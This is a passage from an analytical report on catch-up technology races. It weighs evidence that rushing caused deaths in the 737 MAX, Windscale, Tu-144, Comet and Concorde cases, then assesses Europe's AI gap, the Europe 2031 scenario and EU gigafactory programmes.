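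The ability to stop a project is the hardest condition to apply. A strict reviewer in 1976 would have seen 34 sales, at least $1 billion of public money and a request for more, and might reasonably have cancelled the A300. France and West Germany succeeded by continuing to fund it after disappointing sales, which Britain and France also did with Concorde.

But there was evidence at the time that the A300 and Concorde were different. Air France figures, in a magazine article attached to Cannon's briefing, show that a full A300 used less than half as much fuel per passenger each hour as a full Boeing 707, an older jet. This gave airlines a reason to buy the A300 once they trusted Airbus, whereas Concorde was expensive to fly however good the service.

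## Has rushing to catch up cost lives?

Concorde and the European computer programmes mostly put public money at risk. Critics of catch-up races also blame them for deaths, and tend to cite the same few accidents. But a programme can have a rival and end in disaster without the rivalry causing the disaster. Rushing to catch up killed people only if a rival's lead put the people in charge under pressure, the pressure led them to take an identifiable shortcut, and the shortcut caused the harm. Each step is often easy to believe by itself, but if each is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 34 per cent.

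### The Boeing 737 MAX

The clearest case involves a company, Boeing, rather than a country. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines, and by the following summer the plane had more than a thousand orders. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in August 2011 it instead launched the 737 MAX, an update of a design that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. The MAX entered service in May 2017, sixteen months after Airbus delivered the first A320neo.

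The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward. When the aircraft flew with its nose very high, the engines tended to push it up further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. The aircraft had two sensors on the fuselage that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. During development Boeing extended the software to low speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. If the reading stayed too high, MCAS could act again seconds after the pilots had countered it.

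Pilots who flew the older A320 needed little extra training for the A320neo, and Boeing promised airlines the same for the MAX. It agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator sessions. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff noted that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. The company later got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided on training, although a jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

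The FAA also delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several of the employees with FAA duties knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 survey, 39 per cent of Boeing employees with these duties said they had felt undue pressure.

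*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on its 18-month investigation, describes how the first crash followed a faulty repair. A mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air aircraft. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain didn't record this step in the maintenance log. The following day, 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft fell into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

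The accident investigations in Indonesia and Ethiopia both found that MCAS was central to the crashes. Boeing's defenders have pointed to the airlines' maintenance and pilots. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and its crew the day before had survived the same fault. But both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, and a design that depends on one sensor and on a crew that has never heard of the software leaves little room for ordinary maintenance mistakes.

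The link to Airbus is slightly less certain. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Simulator training costs money, so airlines would have wanted to avoid it even without Airbus. But the A320neo largely determined Boeing's timetable and what Boeing had to promise its customers. Boeing's documents also show employees weighing what they said about MCAS against the promise on training. None of the other cases has such direct evidence for every step.

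### The Windscale fire

In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, burned for about two days and released radioactive material over Britain and Europe. It was one of two reactors that Britain had built to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. By 1957 it was also making material for a hydrogen bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs before Britain did. The United States had stopped sharing nuclear secrets with Britain, its wartime partner, in 1946. British ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb partly for its own sake and partly to persuade Washington to resume cooperation. They were also in a hurry, because the great powers were discussing a ban on nuclear tests that might take effect before Britain had finished developing its bomb.

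Some of the dangers came from the original design. American reactors of this type used water for cooling and stood far from towns in case a loss of water caused an explosion. No site in England or Wales would have met the American rules on distance. The British chose air cooling, which avoided that danger and was cheaper and quicker to build, but it meant blowing air through a hot core and up a chimney. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Terence Price, a young scientist, worried in 1947 about what would happen if the fuel caught fire. The chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, saying nobody could filter two tons of air a second. The physicist John Cockcroft insisted on filters anyway. The chimneys were well advanced by then, so builders had to put the filters at the top. The filters, nicknamed Cockcroft's follies, caught much of the radioactive dust in the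 1957 fire.

The hydrogen bomb programme needed tritium, a form of hydrogen. To produce it, engineers loaded the pile with cartridges containing lithium and flammable magnesium. Managers dismissed warnings from technical staff as engineers put more material into each cartridge and shrank the cooling fins. These changes made the core hotter and moved its hottest spots away from the thermometers.

The fire began during a procedure unrelated to tritium. Graphite, which made up most of the core, stores energy when neutrons strike it, and this energy can escape suddenly as heat. Operators periodically released it in a controlled way by warming the core. On 8 October they thought a release had stalled and warmed the core again. Sir William Penney, who led the official inquiry, concluded that this second heating was too soon and too rapid. He thought it had most likely burst a can of uranium fuel,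 but could not rule out one of the lithium and magnesium cartridges.

The rush for tritium is directly connected to the fire if a tritium cartridge started it, but if uranium did, the rush may only have made a risky reactor somewhat riskier. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's nuclear programme, studied the secret papers and found that the exact cause was still unclear, though she called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" (Barnaby, 1998, *No stranger to fall-out*). The reactor was badly instrumented, and the operators' written guidance for a tricky procedure was a memo of under a hundred words. Haste is hard to separate from inexperience here, because the Americans knew more about graphite than the British and had shared only some of what they knew. Edward Teller had warned British scientists in 1948 that stored energy might ignite the fuel, but they considered the risk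 slight.

Macmillan told Parliament that he wanted to give it "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). But he published only a simplified account, which partly blamed the operators' judgement. He withheld Penney's full report, which stayed secret until 1988. Barnaby writes that Macmillan was very worried about the American reaction, because he was about to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and the two countries signed their agreement in 1958, so the race achieved its purpose.

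Nobody died in the fire. A 1988 government estimate put the eventual number of fatal cancers at about 100, but this figure was calculated from radiation doses, not counted from deaths. The main worry was iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid, especially in children who drink contaminated milk. The authorities therefore banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of countryside.

McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, looked for this harm directly. They compared people born between 1950 and 1958 in the more contaminated areas of Cumbria with those born in the rest of the county. Among 4,709 births in the contaminated areas, they found five cases of thyroid cancer between 1981 and 2020, compared with about seven expected at the rate in the rest of Cumbria. The study lacks cases from before 1981, and its numbers are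 so small that the true rate could still have been about 50 per cent higher than elsewhere in the county. An earlier calculation had predicted about eight extra cases in the affected parts of Cumbria, too few for a study of this size to detect reliably.

### The Tu-144

The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. It began carrying mail in December 1975, less than a month before Concorde's first scheduled passenger flights. The close timing suggests that Soviet leaders cared a great deal about being first.

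On 3 June 1973 a Tu-144 stalled during a display at the Paris Air Show and broke up as its pilots tried to recover. It fell on the town of Goussainville, killing its six crew members and eight people on the ground. French and Soviet investigators never established the cause, and the competing explanations differ widely on the role of haste.

One theory is that the pilot, Mikhail Kozlov, attempted extreme manoeuvres to outdo Concorde, which had flown earlier. Rivalry would then have caused the deaths, but through a risk taken at an air show rather than a flaw in a hurried design. Another is that engineers had altered the flight controls for the display without properly testing them, which would be a clear shortcut. Others believe that Kozlov swerved to avoid a French Mirage fighter that was photographing his aircraft, or that a crew member dropped a film camera into the controls. In either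 case, the race would have had little to do with the crash. The French and Soviet governments had reasons to avoid embarrassing each other, so the official findings are weak evidence.

The Tu-144's later record gives better evidence of haste. The aircraft began carrying passengers in November 1977, when it was clearly not ready. In 1978, Soviet officials asked Concorde's manufacturers for technical help and gave them a list that included more than 200 failures in about 180 hours of service. Passenger service ended after only 55 flights. In May 1978, a newer version caught fire on a test flight because of a fuel leak, and two engineers died in the crash landing.

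No fare-paying passenger ever died in a Tu-144, although the Soviet government put passengers at serious risk for the sake of prestige before it withdrew the aircraft. The deaths occurred on a display flight, on a test flight and on the ground, and there is no good evidence that a rushed schedule caused either crash.

### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. On 8 April, another broke up south of Naples, killing 21.

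Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on each flight. The cabin tore open at the corner of an opening in its skin. The cause was metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads, and wreckage from Elba showed the same kind of failure. A public inquiry under Lord Cohen accepted this explanation and did not blame de Havilland, which had followed standard practice at the time.

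The company had tested for fatigue. A section of cabin withstood about 18,000 cycles of pressure before it cracked, whereas the two aircraft that crashed had made only about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. The result was misleading because the engineers had earlier subjected the same section to twice the normal pressure to check its strength. This stretched the metal at the corners of the windows and made it much more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft airlines were flying.

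Most of the 18,000 cycles took place in 1953, more than a year after the first passengers boarded. The same test on the same section would have given equally reassuring results in 1951, though those who blame haste for the crashes can reasonably say that it should have come before passenger service. More time would have helped only if someone had thought to test a fresh section, and few engineers then understood why that mattered.

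Haste better explains the second crash. After the Elba accident, the airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets while a committee looked for possible causes. The committee concentrated on fire and recommended dozens of modifications. Flights resumed on 23 March 1954, while the navy was still raising the wreckage and before anyone knew why the first aircraft had broken up. The decision to resume was a gamble, and 21 people died as a result in the Naples crash sixteen days later. The Cohen inquiry did not criticise the minister who allowed it, because his expert advisers had supported him.

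It is much less clear that this was a race to catch up. The United States had built most of the Allies' transport aircraft during the war, and Britain had planned the Comet partly to overcome that lead. But by 1954 Britain was ahead in jet airliners, and Boeing did not fly the prototype of its 707 until July. BOAC and the government had a lead to protect and expensive aircraft standing idle, and either could explain the decision without any fear of backwardness.

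### Concorde's tests and its tyres

Concorde began as a race against the Americans, but its makers did not rush it into service. Nearly seven years passed between its first flight in March 1969 and its first scheduled passenger service, compared with less than three for the Comet. Testing included more than 5,000 hours of flying, and British and French authorities wrote special safety standards for supersonic airliners. Engineers at Farnborough, where investigators had found the cause of the Comet crashes, repeatedly heated, cooled and loaded a complete Concorde airframe to find out how it would age.

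Concorde flew for 24 years without a fatal accident. Then, on 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal as it took off from Paris. It crashed less than a minute and a half after one of its tyres burst, according to *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse*, the report by France's accident investigation bureau, BEA. The strip had come off an American DC-10, and BEA found that it had not been made or fitted according to the manufacturer's procedures. A 4.5-kilogram piece of tyre and a large part of the underside of a fuel tank lay near the strip on the runway. The tank had torn open from the inside. The leaking fuel caught fire, and two engines lost thrust. The crash killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground, according to This Day in Aviation's *25 July 2000*.

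Concorde's tyres had a long history of bursting. The aircraft's slender wing produced little lift at low speeds, so it had to take off very fast, which put a heavy load on the tyres. The BEA counted 57 tyre failures before the crash. Twelve damaged the wings or tanks, and in six of these something pierced a tank. Even after improvements, a tyre failed about once in 3,000 flights in the late 1990s, compared with about once in 100,000 for the Airbus A340. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 102 G-BOAB, Friday 14 July 2000* lists a burst tyre on a British Airways Concorde at Heathrow eleven days before the crash, though it relies on unofficial sources.

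The Concorde crash is a poor example of haste, because regulators tested the new aircraft very thoroughly but then paid too little attention to the problems that emerged as it aged. In 1979, debris from burst tyres pierced the tanks of an Air France Concorde leaving Washington. The authorities responded with new inspections and stronger wheels and tyres, but wrongly decided in the early 1980s that the underside of the wing did not need extra protection. By then, Concorde had no supersonic competitor left and no orders to win. After the crash, the BEA recommended better analysis of incidents in service and quicker corrective action.

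The danger was also hard to see because Concordes had made so few flights, roughly 85,000 before the crash. An aircraft that averaged one fatal accident every 100,000 flights would be far more dangerous than an ordinary airliner, but it would still have about a 43 per cent chance of completing 85,000 flights without one.

### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks the five cases by how well the evidence supports the claim that a rush to catch up caused deaths.

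| Case | Pressure from a rival's lead | Shortcut | Link from shortcut to harm | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Strong | Powerful software that relied on one sensor and that pilots knew nothing about | Strong, though poor maintenance contributed | 346 |
| Windscale | Strong | Reactor altered to make tritium quickly | Plausible, but the exact cause is unknown | About 100 predicted, none identified |
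| Tu-144 | Strong | Passenger service before the aircraft was ready | Unknown | 16 in two crashes |
| Comet | Weak, since Britain led in jets | Flights resumed before anyone knew the cause of the first crash | Strong for the second crash only | 56 in two crashes |
| Concorde | Strong in the 1960s, gone by the 1980s | None identified | None | 113 |

The ranking of the Tu-144 and the Comet is debatable. The Soviet Tu-144 was certainly in a race, but nobody can show that the race caused its crashes. The decision to resume Comet flights clearly cost lives, but there is little evidence that a rival's lead prompted it.

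All five cases are in the table because something went badly wrong. They are a poor basis for estimating how dangerous races are, because almost every large aerospace programme has a rival. If 80 of 100 aircraft programmes were chasing a competitor, and 5 per cent of programmes had a fatal design flaw whether or not they were in a race, five would end in disaster, four of them in races. A historian who studied only those disasters might blame racing, even though it made no difference. If chasing a rival doubled the risk to 10 per cent, there would be nine disasters, eight of them in races. The share of disasters involving a race would rise only from 80 to 89 per cent, which is too small a difference to detect in so few cases.

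A fair comparison would also include races that caused no deaths. Airbus also hurried to launch the A320neo, which has had no disaster like the MAX's, and no comparable design flaw emerged in the A300. A race can also be dangerous when neither company is far behind. McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed competed on nearly equal terms with the DC-10 and the TriStar. The DC-10 flew first, and in 1974 a badly designed cargo door caused one to crash near Paris, killing 346 people, as many as died in the two MAX crashes.

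After a crash, investigators read through huge numbers of documents and find employees complaining about deadlines. The House committee received about 600,000 pages on the Boeing 737 MAX. Nobody examines a successful airliner this way, so it is hard to know whether it was unusual that 39 per cent of Boeing's delegated staff felt undue pressure.

A programme's length does not reliably show whether it was rushed. The Tu-144 began carrying passengers almost nine years after its first flight, a longer gap than Concorde's, and that was still too early. The case against the Boeing 737 MAX is strong because investigators could trace a particular decision from a sales promise to its effect in the cockpit, not because Boeing worked quickly.

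### What independent regulators changed

Before the Windscale fire, the Atomic Energy Authority both ran the reactors and judged their safety. Nuclear Engineering International describes the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which began work by 1960, as a direct result of the accident. Ronald Gausden, who had been in charge of the piles when the fire broke out, was one of its first inspectors and became chief inspector in 1976. But the law that introduced licensing at first exempted the Authority's own sites, including Windscale. The inspectorate could supervise civil power stations, but the Authority still judged safety in the part of the industry that had been under the greatest military pressure.

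The findings of the Comet investigation were public, so even Britain's competitors Boeing and Douglas could use them in designing their own jets, and regulators came to expect proper fatigue tests of pressurised cabins. De Havilland lost its lead, since an improved Comet did not enter service until 1958, in the same month as the Boeing 707. Penney's report on Windscale, by contrast, stayed secret for thirty years.

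Regulatory independence mattered most in the MAX case. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian crash came less than five months after Lion Air's. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union's regulator did so the day after that. The FAA, which had relied on Boeing's employees to help certify the aircraft, grounded it only on 13 March, after most of the world had.

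Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the original certification had complied with the rules. The House committee took this as proof that the rules were flawed, and Congress tightened them in December 2020. Even after the reforms, a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had not refitted its bolts. The FAA then limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month.

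The MAX returned to service in the United States at the end of 2020, after a grounding that cost Boeing around $20 billion. MCAS now compares both sensors and can push the nose down only once each time it detects a steep angle. The FAA also made pilots train for the MAX in a simulator, which Boeing had worked for years to avoid.

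## How far behind is Europe in AI, and how does it plan to catch up?

Europe is far behind the United States in the most capable AI models, computing power and private investment. It is less clearly behind in skilled people and in firms' use of AI, and it leads in the machines that make advanced chips. Although much of the gap can be measured, nobody can yet compare the fears about AI with what happened afterwards, as historians can for Concorde or the Plan Calcul.

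### The gap, layer by layer

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the most capable AI models. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese. The French company Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, trails both groups. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

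Training and running large AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and analysts often measure computing power by the electricity the chips use, in gigawatts (GW). According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in June 2026, Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and will reach 2.3 GW by the end of 2026. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) puts the American share at 80 per cent. The AI Futures Project, whose world totals the forecast uses, estimates that all countries except the United States and China together have only about 2 per cent.

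China has about 11.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power measured by electricity use, but only about 5 per cent measured by what its chips can do, because they are less efficient. Europe may therefore have roughly as much usable computing power as China, yet China builds much stronger models. One reason may be that some of the chips in Europe are used by American companies. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google often rent new data-centre space there.

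According to the AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, the highest figure in Europe. Warso and Keseru (2026), in *From Frameworks to Factories*, caution that the index relies on a single commercial provider, which identifies AI companies partly by using software to scan news stories and blogs. A better method could change the totals, but hardly by enough to close a gap this large. The figures also exclude what technology companies spend on their own data centres, and including that spending would widen the gap.

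Europe has many skilled people, but American companies employ some of the best. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Mistral's three founders came from DeepMind and from Meta's laboratory in Paris.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The share ranged from about 5 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark. At about the same time, the US Census Bureau found a share below 20 per cent, but its survey includes the smallest firms, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Such surveys also count a firm that occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised its factory around AI. They are little evidence that Europe is far behind in using AI, though they cannot rule it out.

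The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Every leading AI chip depends on them. But the machines contain American technology, which gives the US government a say over where ASML may sell them, as it once had over sales of France's Caravelle airliners.

Two of Nelson's three signs of a technology gap are clearly present: the United States is a major exporter of AI services, and Europe adopts more AI than it invents. The third sign is higher American productivity, but that lead predates today's AI models, so it is weak evidence of a gap in AI.

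### From opening markets to directing industry

The most influential account of Europe's lag is *The Future of European Competitiveness*, which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission in 2024. Draghi argued that Europe had largely missed the digital revolution brought by the internet, and that the technology sector accounted for most of the difference in productivity growth between Europe and the United States. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. Of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth more than $1 billion, nearly 30 per cent had moved their headquarters abroad.

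Draghi thought Europe had plenty of ideas but was bad at turning them into products, much as the OECD had concluded in 1968. He blamed divided markets, a shortage of risk capital, expensive energy and burdensome rules, though it is disputed how much the rules contribute to the gap. He called for extra investment of €750 billion to €800 billion a year, more than 4 per cent of the EU's economic output, and described the challenge as existential. His account is fully a laggard narrative, but it has much better evidence than most.

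The Commission already feared falling behind in 2018, when it warned in its first communication on AI that the United States was investing heavily and that China wanted to lead the world by 2030. Warso and Keseru recount that its answer then was a framework of rules, which led to the AI Act. By 2025 it was promising huge investments and proposing the AI Omnibus, which would postpone some of the Act's duties. Warso and Keseru think Draghi's report set off this reversal. Fear of falling behind can evidently support opposite policies, depending on what people think a country needs in order to catch up.

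Seidl and Schmitz (2024) argue in *Moving on to not fall behind?* that the fear of falling behind in technology has long driven European integration, but that Europe used to respond mainly by creating markets. In the 1980s, for example, competition from Japan helped persuade governments to form the single market (Lavery, *The EU's new industrial strategy and global disorder*). More recently, Seidl and Schmitz argue, Europe has begun to direct economic activity towards technologies it considers strategically important, in the name of "technological sovereignty". They call this a "geo-dirigiste" turn, after *dirigisme*, the French term for state direction of the economy.

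The contrast applies more to the EU than to national governments. France and Britain were already directing industry in the 1960s, and the European Community paid for the ESPRIT research programme in the 1980s. But the EU's new programmes are much larger, and they fund industrial facilities as well as research.

### The Europe 2031 scenario

On 11 June 2026 a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published *Europe 2031*, a story of nearly 20,000 words about how the continent could lose control of its future. It follows a Commission official and a European who founds a start-up in Silicon Valley. The group says it wrote the story "to shake the continent into action", not as a prediction (Europe 2031, 2026).

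In the story, Europe has few AI data centres and therefore little to bargain with for access to American models. In 2027 criminals use a freely available model to launch a wave of ransomware attacks, and the organisations that had switched to weaker European AI suffer most. By 2029 computing power is so scarce that the United States rations it by country, and American cloud companies halve what they supply to most of Europe. European firms adopt AI more slowly than their competitors and lose business. The leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories. As unemployment rises, tax revenue falls and the euro comes under pressure. In 2031 the United States demands control of ASML.

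Over the same period, Europe's computing capacity grows from 2.3 GW to about 17.5 GW. Its share of the world total rises from 5 per cent to 8 per cent in 2028, then falls back to slightly less than 5. Europe still declines, because computing power becomes far more valuable and Washington becomes willing to withhold it. Readers who doubt either assumption have little reason to accept the rest of the scenario.

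The assumption about Washington soon gained some support. Two days after the scenario came out, the US government demanded that Anthropic deny its latest Fable model to foreigners and to anyone outside the United States, according to *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026). In the scenario, Europe doesn't lose access to frontier models until 2029. The demand makes it more plausible that the United States would ration AI for years, though a single demand doesn't prove it.

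The scenario recommends that Europe attract tens of gigawatts of data centres through cheaper energy and faster permits, with American partners who would guarantee access to frontier models. It proposes a coalition with countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which also hold important positions in the AI supply chain. Under its plan, firms could reorganise work around AI more easily, while governments would retrain and support workers who lose their jobs, as Denmark does. The plan would build on Europe's strengths in robotics and industrial AI. It also calls for politicians to explain what AI could do for society, on the grounds that voters probably won't accept years of disruption merely to avoid something worse.

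In the forecast's more hopeful version, Europe reaches 15 per cent of the world's computing power by 2031, or about 56 GW. Chip factories are already producing all they can, so Europe's extra chips would have to come from other countries' shares, mostly the American one. The plan therefore depends on the United States letting Europe have chips just when, in the scenario, it starts rationing them. The writers hope Europe could use its position in the supply chain, above all ASML, to get the chips.

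Critics quoted by Schaefer object for different reasons. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, thinks copying America's huge data centres and autonomous models would be unsafe. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe argues that investing public money alongside American companies would give Europe a false sense of security. He would rather strengthen what Europe does well, such as lithography, chip packaging and specialised models. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe calls it unfair to portray EU officials as out of touch.

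Daan Juijn, one of the scenario's writers, replies that few European firms can build large data centres, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American ones on its soil. But this would also shut down computers that European firms rely on, so Washington might not believe the threat. On safety, the writers share more of Uuk's concerns than the story suggests. They think there is a serious chance that advanced AI will go badly wrong, and they support the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But they argue that a weak Europe could do little to reduce the danger.

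### InvestAI, AI factories and gigafactories

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The total included €20 billion for "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres, according to the Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). About €150 billion was a pledge by a group of more than 110 companies and other organisations, rather than public money. The group has not disclosed how much each member will invest. The other €50 billion was to come through a new EU facility. In July 2026 officials were still finalising the facility's structure and had raised no private capital for it, according to EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026).

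InvestAI's €200 billion matches the total of the EU's 2018 target, which was €20 billion a year for a decade, although Warso and Keseru describe it as ten times the earlier ambition. Whether InvestAI is an increase depends on how quickly the money arrives and how much of it would have gone into AI anyway. This is hard to check because the EU has no consistent way of labelling AI spending in its budget. The European Court of Auditors recommended one in 2024, but the Commission rejected it.

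The AI factories are further along. These are centres attached to public supercomputers, where small companies and start-ups can get computing time and expert help for free. *AI Factories*, a web page by EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, lists 19 as established, along with 13 smaller "antennas". It mostly describes what the six newest will do or aim to do, so fewer than 19 are probably in full operation.

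The EU and national governments plan to provide about €10 billion for the gigafactories and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 advanced chips for each of four smaller sites and 100,000 for each of three larger ones. The EU would contribute up to €500 million to each smaller site and up to €1 billion to each larger one, for a total of up to €5 billion, which national governments have to match. But the EU has committed only €1 billion so far, and the remaining €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

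According to Open Future, the consortium that builds a site has to raise the construction money itself, and the EU and national governments promise to buy computing time once the site is running. This protects taxpayers much better than the Concorde treaty did, since they should owe little for a site that never opens. Because there may be little other demand for the computing time, the organisers allow large foreign cloud companies to become major customers, even though the programme is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on them. The chips will be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). Airbus also relied on American engines, but it could choose between suppliers, and no competitor was buying most of their output.

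The programme is running late. The Commission planned to invite bids in the first quarter of 2026 but did so on 30 July. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived three weeks before the November deadline, which the organisers then extended by three weeks. They have since moved the deadline to 30 December for one part of the call and 4 February 2027 for the other. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the February date gives governments time to approve their share of the money.

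The lack of early bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders often wait until the last moment. In November, Nokia, Telia and three other firms announced a joint bid for a Nordic and Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The Spanish government is bidding with Catalonia's government, Telefónica, Banco Santander and others. If EuroHPC JU chooses the winners in early 2027 as planned, the first sites should open by the second half of 2028.

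| Programme | Promised | Firm public money | Working in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI as a whole | €200 billion, mostly private | No reliable total | Not a set of sites |
| AI factories | 19 centres | About €2.6 billion of investment | Most of the 19, though some are new |
| Gigafactories | About €30 billion for up to seven sites | €1 billion from the EU, to be matched by governments | None |

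The seven gigafactories would have at least 600,000 chips between them. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, they would use roughly 1.2 GW. That is about 7 per cent of the 17.5 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for Europe in 2031 if policy does not change, and 0.3 per cent of the world total. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, reports that the sites would more than double the EU's AI computing power. Both comparisons can be roughly right, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity and the forecast includes countries outside the EU. But the American company xAI already had 100,000 chips at one site in 2024. As with Concorde, the leaders may have moved on by the time the sites open.

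### Rival strategies

Europeans disagree about what this effort should achieve, largely because they make different assumptions about how fast AI will progress and how reliable foreign suppliers will be.

| Strategy | Assumption about AI progress | Assumption about foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Build frontier models | Fast, but a latecomer can still catch up | They may cut Europe off from models, but not from chips |
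| An "Airbus" or "CERN" for AI | Slow enough for governments to set up a joint institution | The same |
| Second mover | Rival models become similar and cheap | Competition keeps them reliable |
| Public purposes | Useful systems do not need the newest model | Less important if Europe can run its own systems |
| Bargaining power, as in Europe 2031 | Very fast | Reliable only if they need something from Europe |

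Supporters of European frontier models can point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the leaders in early 2025 with relatively little computing power. Europe also has Mistral to build on. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the company in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder. But Europe 2031 makes a strong counter-argument that companies with more chips can use the same methods and find new ones more easily, so more efficient methods help the leaders too. It considers Europe unlikely to compete meaningfully in large language models.

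Others want European countries to pool their efforts, and usually cite Airbus or CERN as examples. Airbus sells aircraft, so an Airbus for AI would need customers who preferred its models to American ones. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does basic research that European governments have paid for jointly since the 1950s. A CERN for AI could succeed without selling anything, for example by researching AI safety or publishing models for everyone to use. Von der Leyen has compared the gigafactories to CERN, but CERN concentrates its largest machines in one place, whereas the EU wants gigafactories in at least seven countries. Spreading them out may win political support, as spreading contracts did for Ariane, but it makes training one very large model harder. Speed is also a problem, because Airbus delivered its first A300 seven years after governments agreed to develop it,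 while AI companies now replace their best models within months.

The case for staying out of the race resembles Nelson's advice to license American technology. In *The smart second mover*, Saa-Requejo argues that Europe should become an expert user of models that others develop. The United States and Germany did something similar in the nineteenth century by applying British inventions on a large scale. Nobody knows whether the profits from AI will go to chip makers, model developers or the firms that use the models. If competition makes models cheap, a carmaker or drug company with its own data and expertise may gain more than the developer. The Swedish company Spotify built a worldwide business on phones whose software Apple and Google control, but European telephone companies gained much less from the same phones.

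Saa-Requejo would require developers to use common standards so that customers could switch easily and avoid depending on one supplier. Europe would also pool industrial and health data, subsidise firms that build AI into their work, compare different approaches to education and remove some of its AI rules. But the leading developers are all American. Switching between them protects a European firm against high prices but not against a US government order that applies to all of them. Models that firms have already downloaded offer better protection, since nobody can easily take them back, but they would gradually fall behind newer ones.

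A public-purpose investment strategy would start with what hospitals, schools or public offices need and then pay for suitable data, models and computers. Open Future objects that the gigafactory plans rest on an assumption that Europeans will want very large computing sites, and that building them pushes European AI towards large-scale computing whether or not it is useful. Nelson had made a similar complaint about supersonic airliners. Public-purpose programmes can succeed even if Europe never catches up. They do less well if AI advances very quickly, because a specialised hospital system that takes five years to build may be worse than an ordinary commercial model by the time it is finished.

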